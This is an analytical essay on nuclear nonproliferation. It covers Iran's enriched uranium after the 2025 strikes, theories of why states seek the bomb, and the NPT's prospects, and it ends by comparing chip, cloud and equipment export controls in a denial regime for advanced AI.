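The IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the eve of the June 2025 strikes. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten of the agency's 25-kilogram "significant quantities". Since the strikes, no inspector has confirmed how much of the stock survives, where it is or whether Iran has enriched it further. The agency and Western governments believe that most of it is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

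The agency also cannot account for 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) reports. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that much of the most highly enriched material was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats believe the new enrichment plant is in the same tunnels. Inspectors were due to see the plant on the day Israel attacked, and the agency now says it "does not know" exactly where the plant is, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

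Inspectors used to visit Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. By November 2026 they could visit only the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent and has little to do with the dispute. The agency told its members that month that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The agency lacked the evidence to decide, and its statement does not mean that it has found a diversion.

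Iran's missing centrifuges may matter as much as its missing uranium. Iran stopped letting inspectors monitor its centrifuge production in 2021, so nobody outside the country knows how many machines it had in storage when it was bombed. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a single cascade of fewer than 200 of its better centrifuges could turn 60 per cent uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb in about a month, and a building just large enough to hold that cascade would be hard to find.

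Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must first condemn the earlier attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iranian officials also argue that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets. A government hiding material for a bomb would use the same argument, so the refusal is weak evidence of what Iran intends.

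### Did sanctions slow the programme or bring Iran to a bargain?

Sanctions had some success in denying Iran technology before 2013. Iran relied on the crude centrifuge it had bought from the Khan network and struggled to import the carbon fibre and special steel that better models need. About half of its 19,000 machines were not running in November 2013. But sanctions were not the only cause of these problems. The Stuxnet computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had wrecked about a thousand centrifuges by 2010, and the stolen design was itself unreliable. After 2018 Iran installed thousands of better centrifuges despite American sanctions, so it had evidently found or made the parts by then.

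Scholars disagree more sharply about whether sanctions produced the 2015 agreement. Richard Nephew, who helped to design the American measures, argues in *The Art of Sanctions* (2017) that sanctions work when the pain they cause overcomes the target's resolve and the target can see how to get them lifted. By his account, Iran fits this pattern well. Its oil income collapsed, and in 2013 voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end the country's isolation.

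In *Losing an Enemy* (2017), Trita Parsi gives more credit to an American concession. Washington had long insisted that Iran give up enrichment entirely, and the talks made progress once it signalled in Oman that it could accept a limited programme. The Oman channel opened before Rouhani's election, which supports Parsi. So does the record of 2005, when the Europeans turned down Iran's offer to start with 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The agreement reached after ten years of sanctions let Iran run 5,060.

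These arguments are easier to combine than their proponents suggest. Iran had wanted recognition of its right to enrich uranium since at least 2005, so the US concession on enrichment does not by itself explain why Iran accepted much tighter inspections and shipped most of its uranium abroad. Relief from sanctions gave it a reason to do so, but this worked only because the United States had stopped demanding that Iran end enrichment, which Iran would not do.

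The present campaign is a harsher test. The US Treasury says that Iran has loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August, according to Okaz's *بزشكيان يتحدث عن الحل السلمي.. إيران تتمسك بالشروط السبعة*. Food prices have more than doubled in a year, and President Masoud Pezeshkian has told Iranians that "we have no money", according to another Okaz report. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that this hardship makes military action unnecessary, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. So far Iran has responded by keeping the strait closed. The oil claim comes from the department running the campaign. Losing income now would also not affect uranium that Iran enriched before June 2025.

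### Did the strikes cut supply and raise demand?

Political scientists debated this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012. Kroenig argued in *Time to Attack Iran* that American strikes could destroy the main plants and set the programme back by years, and that this was better than living with an Iranian bomb. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, replied in *Not Time to Attack Iran* that an attack would strengthen Iran's desire for a weapon and push the programme into secrecy. Later that year, Kenneth Waltz similarly argued in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* that sanctions made Iran feel more vulnerable and so gave it more reason to want a deterrent.

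Kroenig was right about the plants. Iran had about 20,000 centrifuges in June 2025, and after the strikes it had no enrichment plant that outsiders know to be working. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, whose experience is harder to replace than equipment. But the strikes seem to have spared much of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and they ended the inspections that had shown where it was. They greatly reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but may have had much less effect on its ability to build a few bombs from the uranium it already had.

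Kahl's prediction about secrecy has also held up reasonably well, but his prediction about demand is harder to judge. More Iranians in high positions now openly want a bomb, or at least the freedom to build one. A member of parliament's security committee has called for enrichment to 90 per cent, and Tehran's interim Friday prayer leader has presented a new nuclear doctrine as a popular demand. But Iranian officials have threatened many times to leave the NPT, partly to gain leverage. Mohsen Rezaei, who now heads the National Security Council, said in early November that nobody had decided to change the doctrine, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

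Iraq offers the closest precedent. Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam Hussein began a serious weapons programme only after Israel bombed his reactor in 1981, which supports Kahl's argument. Iraq then spent a decade and billions of dollars without finishing a weapon, which gives Kroenig's argument some support. Iran starts from a much stronger position than Iraq did, since it already knows how to enrich uranium.

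Iran's case also fits Debs and Monteiro's theory. They expect a weak state without a nuclear-armed ally to want the bomb and to be attacked before it has one, and Iran was attacked twice. Russia and China sold it goods and voted for it in Vienna, but neither fought for it. The theory explains the years before the attacks less well. American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Fear of attack could explain that restraint, but it fits poorly with Iran's continued enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent, which made an attack more likely.

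### Khamenei's ruling and his successor

One explanation for why Iran did not build a bomb is that Ali Khamenei did not want one. El Comercio dates his religious ruling, or fatwa, against nuclear and biological weapons to 2003. He held to it in public until his death, while Iran went from a suspended programme to a stock of near-weapon-grade uranium. If technical ability or outside threats had decided whether Iran built a bomb, it would probably have had one by about 2022. Politicians and clerics began pressing in earnest to revise the ruling only after he died, and the next supreme leader will have the final say over leaving the NPT. This is good evidence that one person could keep the programme from producing a weapon.

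Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons is weaker evidence of his motives. Iran's organised weapons work before 2003 also took place under him. He stopped it in the year that inspectors arrived at Natanz and American troops overthrew the government of neighbouring Iraq, so the ruling may have given a religious justification for a decision he made out of caution. The ruling also suited a government that wanted bargaining power, because it forbade the weapon but allowed everything leading up to it.

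Mojtaba Khamenei's succession is a poor test of leader-based theories. The leader changed while the country and its nuclear material stayed the same, but he took over during a war that had begun with his father's killing. If he orders a bomb, his beliefs and the attacks will both be plausible reasons.

The theories also lead to different predictions about him. Hymans would expect a leader who sees the United States as an enemy with opposite values, and Iran as its equal, to want the weapon, though the father could be described the same way and apparently did not want it. Fuhrmann and Horowitz would code the father as a former rebel, because the Shah's police jailed him repeatedly for opposing the monarchy, but not the son, who was nine when it fell. On that measure alone, the risk went down in March 2026, though few people watching Iran would believe that it did.

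### Which factions gained?

In Solingen's theory, sanctions should help when they hurt a programme's supporters and backfire when they ruin the groups that want to trade with the world. There is evidence for both in Iran. Rouhani's victory in 2013 suggests that pressure can help politicians who promise to end it. He won again with 57 per cent of the vote in 2017, after most sanctions had been lifted.

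The American withdrawal discredited his policy. Hardliners won parliament in 2020 and the presidency in 2021. Narges Bajoghli, Vali Nasr and colleagues argue in *How Sanctions Work* (2024) that years of sanctions impoverished Iran's middle class and strengthened the state and the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that also controls much of the economy. Sanctions cut off private exporters, such as firms selling carpets to Germany, from their customers and shift business to organisations that control ports and smuggling routes.

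However, election results are an imperfect measure of the effect of sanctions. A council of clerics and jurists disqualified most of the hardliners' serious opponents in 2020 and 2021, and could have done so without sanctions. In 2024, after six years of renewed American pressure, Pezeshkian won the presidency on a promise to negotiate. The timing of relief seems to matter, because a moderate could point to a deal within reach in 2013, but in 2018 his opponents could use the deal's failure against him.

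The war has moved power further towards the security services. On 4 December Pezeshkian asked for a peaceful settlement, while Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, said there would be "no exceptions" to the seven conditions. Foreign ministry spokesmen defend the calls for a new nuclear doctrine by citing the bombing and America's withdrawal in 2018 from the 2015 agreement. The people who negotiated that agreement can say little in reply.

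### Pressure with and without a bargain

From 2006 to 2013 Iran faced growing pressure without a deal it would accept, and its number of centrifuges, enrichment level and uranium stock all rose. From 2013 to 2018 it had a deal, with the threat that sanctions would return if it cheated, and all three fell. They rose again after the United States withdrew, and the enrichment level and stock went far past their earlier peaks. This pattern supports combining pressure with a bargain. North Korea's plutonium programme likewise stopped only during the Agreed Framework.

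Defenders of pressure can reasonably reply that the deal came after the harshest sanctions Iran had yet faced, so the earlier period of pressure alone may have produced the results credited to bargaining. They can also reply that the limits were temporary, so the agreement might only have postponed the programme's growth to the 2030s. We can't know whether it would have done more, because the United States withdrew too early.

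The strikes shut down more enrichment capacity in 12 days than the agreement removed in years. But under the agreement, inspectors could confirm that Iran had about 124 kilograms of uranium, none of it enriched above 3.67 per cent. They have now lost track of more than nine tonnes. Whether this is a better position than under the agreement depends on how much of the uranium Iran can still reach and whether its new leader wants to use it.

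Iran's case alone cannot show which policy worked, because several possible causes always changed at once. The suspension of 2003 coincided with the invasion of Iraq, the sanctions of 2010 with Stuxnet, and the talks of 2013 with an election. Nobody can observe what Iran would have done without sanctions, or if its nuclear agreement had survived. In 2026 Iran experienced a war, a blockade and a change of supreme leader within a few months, and each is the main cause of nuclear decisions according to some theory. If Iran builds a bomb in the next few years, realists, scholars who study leaders and critics of sanctions will all be able to say that they expected it. If it does not, defenders of air strikes and of the blockade will each claim credit.

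## Which view best predicts how long the nonproliferation regime will last

Iran's case is easy to explain afterwards, so predicting future events is a fairer test of these theories. Past forecasts were mostly too pessimistic. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By the end of 1975 there were at most seven, including India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal.

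The Pentagon had made a more cautious prediction a few weeks earlier, according to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021). It expected eight more states to get the bomb, for a total of 12, and thought that cost, lack of military need, legal limits and moral pressure might deter others. Even 12 was too high, since more than sixty years later only nine states have the bomb.

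Kennedy was warning as much as predicting. His figures for 1970 and 1975 applied "unless we are successful" in talks on a nuclear test ban, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban that summer. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller suggests that the fear that nuclear energy would spread weapons was partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because governments that shared it took steps to prevent proliferation. If he is right, the failure of past forecasts is a poor reason to relax those efforts, because they might be part of why the forecasts failed.

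### New programmes by decade

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, lists 17 weapons projects by the year they began, mostly using Singh and Way's dates.

| Decade | Programmes started | Of these, produced a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 3 | 3 |
| 1950s | 3 | 3 |
| 1960s | 1 | 1 |
| 1970s | 6 | 2 |
| 1980s | 3 | 1 |
| 1990s | 0 | 0 |
| 2000s | 1 | 0 |

All seven programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. The three later successes took about 17 years on average. In 1976 the strategist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even fairly non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making a bomb.

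Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, calculates that a new nuclear power has appeared every seven years on average. The pace has probably slowed, because if that rate still held and new nuclear powers appeared at random, the chance of seeing none in the 20 years since North Korea's first test would be about 6 per cent.

### How much of this is due to the treaty?

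More nuclear weapons programmes began in the 1970s, the NPT's first decade, than in any other decade, so the timing is not obvious evidence that the treaty prevented them. But only 57 states had joined by the end of 1970, and several governments with active programmes stayed out. An essay on the history website Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier" and compares it to a white picket fence.

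Treaty membership looks more important among the ten programmes that began after 1970. Yugoslavia, Iraq, Iran and Syria were already members when they started, and none has produced a weapon. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, the three that succeeded, all started outside the treaty. However, Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, so inspections and legal promises were not the only obstacles those two countries faced.

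The bigger problem is that governments choose whether to join. CSIS distinguishes three kinds of member. Some never wanted a bomb, and joined because membership required little of them and gave them access to nuclear technology. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then kept them from building it. In the third kind, a later government regretted joining but could not leave without revealing its intentions. The treaty restrains only the last two kinds, and outsiders cannot reliably tell them from the first because every government has reason to say it never wanted a bomb.

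Statistical studies disagree about whether membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation. Of 13 that CSIS cites, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS considers a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the best attempt so far. They estimated how likely each country was to join in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

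That is a large difference, and Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that only a very strong hidden factor could reverse it. But a government's private wish for a bomb could be such a factor, and governments try to hide it. The treaty probably reduces proliferation, though perhaps by less than these figures suggest.

Miller counts Jeffrey Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb* among the recent works that credit American policy and the wider regime with keeping the number of nuclear states low. Kaplow finds that members are more likely to pursue weapons after recent violations, which suggests how the regime could fail. One violation might do little harm by itself, but several close together could persuade other governments that restraint no longer serves their interests.

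### What each view predicts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It could stay in force long after it had stopped preventing proliferation, so the number of states that start or finish weapons programmes is a better measure of how well the regime is working than the number of members.

| View | The regime should last while | What threatens it now |
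|---|---|---|
| Supply side | Few states can make fissile material | Simple centrifuges, and suppliers that permit enrichment |
| Security | Threatened states trust their protectors | Doubts about American guarantees |
| Prestige and identity | The bomb carries a stigma, and few leaders combine fear with pride | Respectable politicians who discuss getting one |
| Domestic coalitions | Governments that depend on trade stay in power | Tariffs and economic nationalism |
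| Bargaining | The great powers would rather restrain their clients than arm them | Rivalry among the United States, Russia and China |

The supply-side prediction has the worst record so far. Centrifuges became easier to build after the 1970s, yet fewer governments started weapons programmes. Export controls tightened over the same period, which could help explain why later programmes were slow and often failed, but not why so many governments that could have built a bomb never tried. Mark Hibbs, in Squassoni's collection, expects most civilian nuclear technology to change little for at least two decades, so a technical breakthrough is unlikely to end the regime soon.

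The other four views all predicted some restraint. It is hard to tell from past evidence which of them predicts best, because from the 1990s the United States had no equal, its allies mostly trusted it, world trade grew, and the norm against new nuclear states was strong. Several of those conditions are now weakening at different speeds, which gives researchers a better chance of finding out.

### The 2026 Review Conference

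Diplomats failed to agree on a document at the treaty's review conference in New York in May 2026, but Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that members still expressed general support for the treaty. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear plants.

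Goodman concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, since the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional dispute. In *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Chatham House doubts that removing the dispute over Iran would have been enough, because there were also serious disagreements about North Korea and Ukraine. Chatham House's reading is more convincing, because Russia, China and Iran also blocked a purely procedural agreement on improving the review process.

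A failed conference does not predict much, however. Members also failed to agree on a final document in 1990, and the following decade was one of the treaty's best. France, China and South Africa joined, and no new weapons programme began. The passages each government tried to remove from the text are a more useful guide.

The draft originally included a paragraph on North Korea's weapons. According to Sethi and Samudra (2026), Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep language calling on North Korea to give them up, but the paragraph was dropped after Russia objected. North Korea sells Russia ammunition, and Russia's protection of it looks like the breakdown of collusion that Coe and Vaynman would expect.

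Yet the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. They can evidently still cooperate to protect their own arsenals, even when they disagree about how to treat other states' arsenals. The United States also tried to remove support for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the great majority of states resisted and the language stayed. This is some evidence that norms can still constrain a great power, although the whole document then failed.

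Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that verbal support for the treaty remains strong but governments have done little to act on it. Non-nuclear states complain especially about disarmament. On the prestige view, the nuclear powers' reliance on their own weapons should gradually make other states want them too. Miller finds little support for this in earlier research, which suggests that American disarmament policy did not strongly influence whether important countries committed to the regime.

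### Allies that doubt their protector

In 2024 Miller expected Washington to be able and willing to keep Japan and South Korea non-nuclear. He pointed out that allies have doubted American promises since the early Cold War, and that Washington has usually managed these allies with reassurance and threats. Its ability has probably not changed much since 2024, but its willingness is harder to assume, given the doubts about American commitments that SIPRI reported in 2026.

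South Korea is the ally to watch most closely. In 2025 the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found that 76 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. With that much public support, a stigma against the bomb can hardly explain the country's restraint. But the political scientist Victor Cha's 2024 survey of South Korean elites, including officials, scholars and business people, found only about a third in favour. President Lee Jae-myung said in Washington in August 2025 that his country would keep to the NPT.

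The gap between public and elite support for a South Korean bomb fits Solingen's theory, since business people and officials know how much an exporting country would lose from sanctions. It fits the security view equally well, because they also know how much South Korea still depends on American troops. Poll respondents, moreover, can usually say they want a bomb without having to choose between it and an alliance.

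Japan's debate is more cautious. In December 2025 an official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government replied that it still held to its policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, producing them or allowing them into the country. The episode suggests that the taboo has weakened among people close to power, but that the government still feels obliged to disown such remarks.

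European states have so far mainly looked for another protector. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should pursue the most modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons. The same month Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, called for talks with France and Britain about sharing nuclear protection. According to Sethi and Samudra, France's president announced a policy of "forward deterrence" less than two months before the 2026 conference, extending nuclear cooperation to eight European partners. Miller observes that Finland and Sweden joined NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine, instead of seeking their own nuclear weapons.

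These choices are close to what the security view predicts. Governments that feel less safe want more nuclear protection, and relying on an ally's weapons is cheaper and less dangerous than building their own. But France has fewer than a tenth as many warheads as the United States, and its next president may be less willing to offer protection. If Europeans come to doubt both protectors, Germany and Poland will have to decide whether to build their own weapons, which they have so far avoided doing.

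### Enrichment and submarines

Washington has meanwhile loosened the controls on some allies. In a joint statement in November 2025, the United States approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines and supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing, technologies it had worked hard to keep from South Korea in the 1970s.

Nuclear-powered submarines complicate inspections because a non-nuclear member of the NPT may remove nuclear material from ordinary safeguards while using it to power warships. Australia plans to acquire such submarines from the United States and Britain, but it has agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for them. A country with both nuclear-powered submarines and its own enrichment plant would have a legal reason to keep some enriched uranium away from inspectors.

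If being able to build a bomb tempts states to build one, South Korea should move closer to a bomb once it can enrich uranium, even if its alliance with the United States stays strong. The security view predicts that enrichment will make little difference as long as American troops remain and Seoul trusts the United States to protect it. Japan's long restraint supports the security view. However, the Japanese public strongly opposed nuclear weapons when Japan acquired enrichment and reprocessing, whereas most South Koreans now favour a South Korean bomb.

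### Saudi Arabia and Turkey

Miller thinks the Middle East is more dangerous than East Asia. He argues that Washington can threaten to withdraw protection from an ally, but with an enemy it has to rely on economic pressure and credible offers, both of which have become less effective. He warned in April 2024 that Iran might try for a bomb, believing that the United States and Israel would not go to war to stop it. The two countries attacked Iran fourteen months later. Their willingness to use force may deter other governments from seeking nuclear weapons, but it may also persuade them that only a finished weapon would keep them safe.

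Miller expects that Saudi Arabia would consider building a bomb if Iran got one. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible". Its energy minister said in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and in November it and the United States announced that they had finished negotiating a civilian nuclear agreement. It is hard to tell from these steps whether Saudi Arabia is preparing to build a bomb, because a government that wanted leverage over Washington would do much the same.

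The two domestic theories give conflicting predictions for Saudi Arabia. The crown prince has concentrated power, which by Way and Weeks's findings raises the risk that he will seek nuclear weapons. But he has also staked his rule on foreign investment, which in Solingen's theory should make him more careful. He may still think that an ally with so much oil and money would escape serious punishment. Miller sees some of the same risk, since he expects great powers competing for Saudi friendship to be reluctant to press Riyadh.

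President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said in 2019 that he could not accept other countries having nuclear missiles while Turkey was not allowed them. This sounds like a complaint about status as much as security. But Turkey, which has been in NATO since 1952 and in the NPT since 1980, is not known to have started a weapons programme. Its restraint under Erdoğan suggests that either the alliance or its dependence on foreign trade and finance has mattered more than concern about status.

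### What to watch before 2031

The next review conference is due in 2031. Several things could happen by then that would support some views and embarrass others.

| Possible event | Would support | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea starts enriching, the alliance holds and no weapons programme follows | Security | Supply side |
| American troops leave South Korea, which stays non-nuclear without a new protector | Domestic coalitions or norms | Security |
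| Iran tests a weapon, and Saudi Arabia starts a programme while Turkey does not | Security | Supply side |
| A new leader starts a programme while threats and guarantees stay the same | Leaders' identities | Security |
| Russia and China join the United States in punishing a violator that is useful to one of them | Continued collusion | The claim that rivalry has ended it |

Comparing Saudi Arabia and Turkey would be especially useful because both would be reacting to the same event. Turkey has more industry and engineers, so the supply-side view predicts that it would be at least as likely to move first. Saudi Arabia has no guarantee as firm as NATO's, so the security view predicts that Saudi Arabia would move first. The test would be imperfect because Saudi Arabia is also a more bitter rival of Iran and might buy what it could not build.

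Some of these events may stay hidden for years, as Syria's programme did for about six, so researchers should also look for indirect signs. These include a country refusing an additional protocol, buying far more enrichment capacity than its reactors need, or no longer letting inspectors see its centrifuges.

On present evidence, the security and bargaining views together best predict the next five or ten years. The states most likely to reconsider staying non-nuclear are those that doubt their protectors, and what they do will depend largely on whether Washington still opposes an ally's bomb and whether other great powers help or hinder it. Supply mainly determines which of these states could act quickly. The other views are more useful for individual countries, but they are weaker guides to the regime's future because they depend on who governs in places like Seoul and Riyadh, and no one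 can say who that will be in 2031.

None of these views justifies a precise date for the regime's end. At the historical average of one new nuclear power every seven years, the chance of at least one more within five years is about 51 per cent. Counting only the period since 1991, in which North Korea was the sole newcomer, the chance is about 13 per cent. The lower figure is the better starting point for US allies, provided that the United States keeps restraining them as it has since then. It is probably too low for Iran, because Iran already has the uranium and has been attacked twice.

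## Which levers a regime to deny advanced AI could pull

The United States and several allies already run a partial denial regime for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mainly by restricting access to hardware. Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, so a country that can neither buy nor make such chips will struggle to build the best models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes its 2022 controls as restricting China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. This is a supply-side policy, and Washington has done little to reduce China's demand for advanced AI.

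### The controls in late 2026

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction more than once. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers for domestic use, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

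Between December and May the Commerce Department approved the shipment of 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). It is unclear how many arrived. Beijing was restricting imports to encourage Chinese firms to use domestic processors, and about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said China had largely refused deliveries even before that. American policy still allowed licensed sales, so Beijing's import limits and then Nvidia's own decision held these chips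 back.

On 16 November BIS issued a remote-access rule that extends the controls to Chinese companies renting computing power from data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Three days later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI.

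### Have the controls slowed China?

The clearest sign of an effect is in chip production. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, makes AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports an industry estimate that only about 40 per cent of these chips are usable, compared with the usual 80. If that is right, SMIC has to print about twice as many chips as a normal factory to get the same number of usable ones.

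The effect on AI models is harder to see. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On its capability index, the gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

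Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. The difference suggests that some developers train for the public tests. The results were similar for Chinese open models alone. In September, Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though he gave no measurements and had an obvious reason to claim a large lead.

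The newest assessment, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026), considers usefulness rather than test scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that have earned the American company Anthropic most of its revenue. This is compatible with a lag of several months, because a customer may not need the best model available.

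None of these estimates measures the effect of the controls. Chinese developers might trail because they have fewer chips, less money or fewer paying customers to learn from, and nobody can observe how they would have done with unlimited American chips. Given the production figures, the controls have probably raised China's costs and slowed it somewhat. The estimates of the lag suggest a delay of months, far less than the years by which export controls may have delayed some nuclear programmes.

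### The supply levers compared

The table rates six things a denial regime could restrict. The ratings and the nuclear counterparts are inferences from the two records, not findings by specialists in chip controls.

| Lever | Concentration of supply | Ease of monitoring | Time for substitutes to arise | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | Moderate | Years | Centrifuges |
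| Chip-making equipment | Very high | Good | Many years | Special parts and steel for centrifuges |
| Cloud access | Fairly high | Good | As long as building domestic data centres | Supplies of reactor fuel |
| Model weights | High until someone copies them | Poor after copying | Months | Weapon designs |
| Open release | Low | Very good | Months | Published research |
| Skilled people | Low | Poor | Years to train, but many countries have them | Nuclear engineers |

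### Chips and the machines that make them

AI chips are more like centrifuges than the fissile material they are often compared with, because a chip or a centrifuge can go on producing for years, while a bomb uses up its uranium. A few American companies design most of the best chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, so Washington can intervene at the factory instead of tracking every buyer. The November rule does this by requiring manufacturers anywhere to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if Washington has not approved or authorised the company that designed them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

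Tracking chips after the sale is harder because they are small and there are millions of them. The rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers whose shipments are reported monthly. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the reports must name the parties, destination, product and quantity. This resembles the accounting side of nuclear safeguards, but there is no counterpart to the IAEA's inspectors, who check a state's declarations on site. A bill before Congress would require the Commerce Department to track chips to ensure they stay where they are supposed to be.

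Lithography machines are easier to control, because they are large, need regular servicing and come from few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and all of the more advanced extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. It restricted the best DUV machines in 2023, but an estimate reported by Hindustan Times suggests that the number in Chinese factories has since more than doubled, to at least 340.

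Allied rules on chipmaking equipment still differ, much as nuclear suppliers' rules did in the 1970s. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese companies may. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies a deadline to adopt American restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* gives the deadline as 150 days, after which Washington would extend its own rules to foreign companies. Congress is deciding this month whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill.

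According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that DUV lithography is the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. Opponents say the bill would harm Western toolmakers, which use their income from China to stay ahead, and would speed up China's efforts to replace them. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

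Both sides could be right, since equipment may be the easiest thing to control and controlling it may still create a competitor. The growth in Chinese suppliers' share is weak evidence against the controls, because Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the controls began. But China can retaliate in ways that most targets of nuclear controls could not. It restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in 2026 it adopted decrees under which companies can face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

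### Cloud access, weights and people

A cloud provider rents out computing power and keeps the chips, so it can check its customers and cut them off. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips and that the rule covers 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

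Renting computing power resembles buying reactor fuel from abroad. A government whose companies rely on American data centres would be open to the kind of pressure Washington put on Taiwan in 1977 through its control of fuel, though only until it had built data centres of its own. The rule also puts pressure on third countries. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements when governments tolerate evasion. If Miller's argument about threats carries over, this pressure should work best on countries that depend on American trade. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

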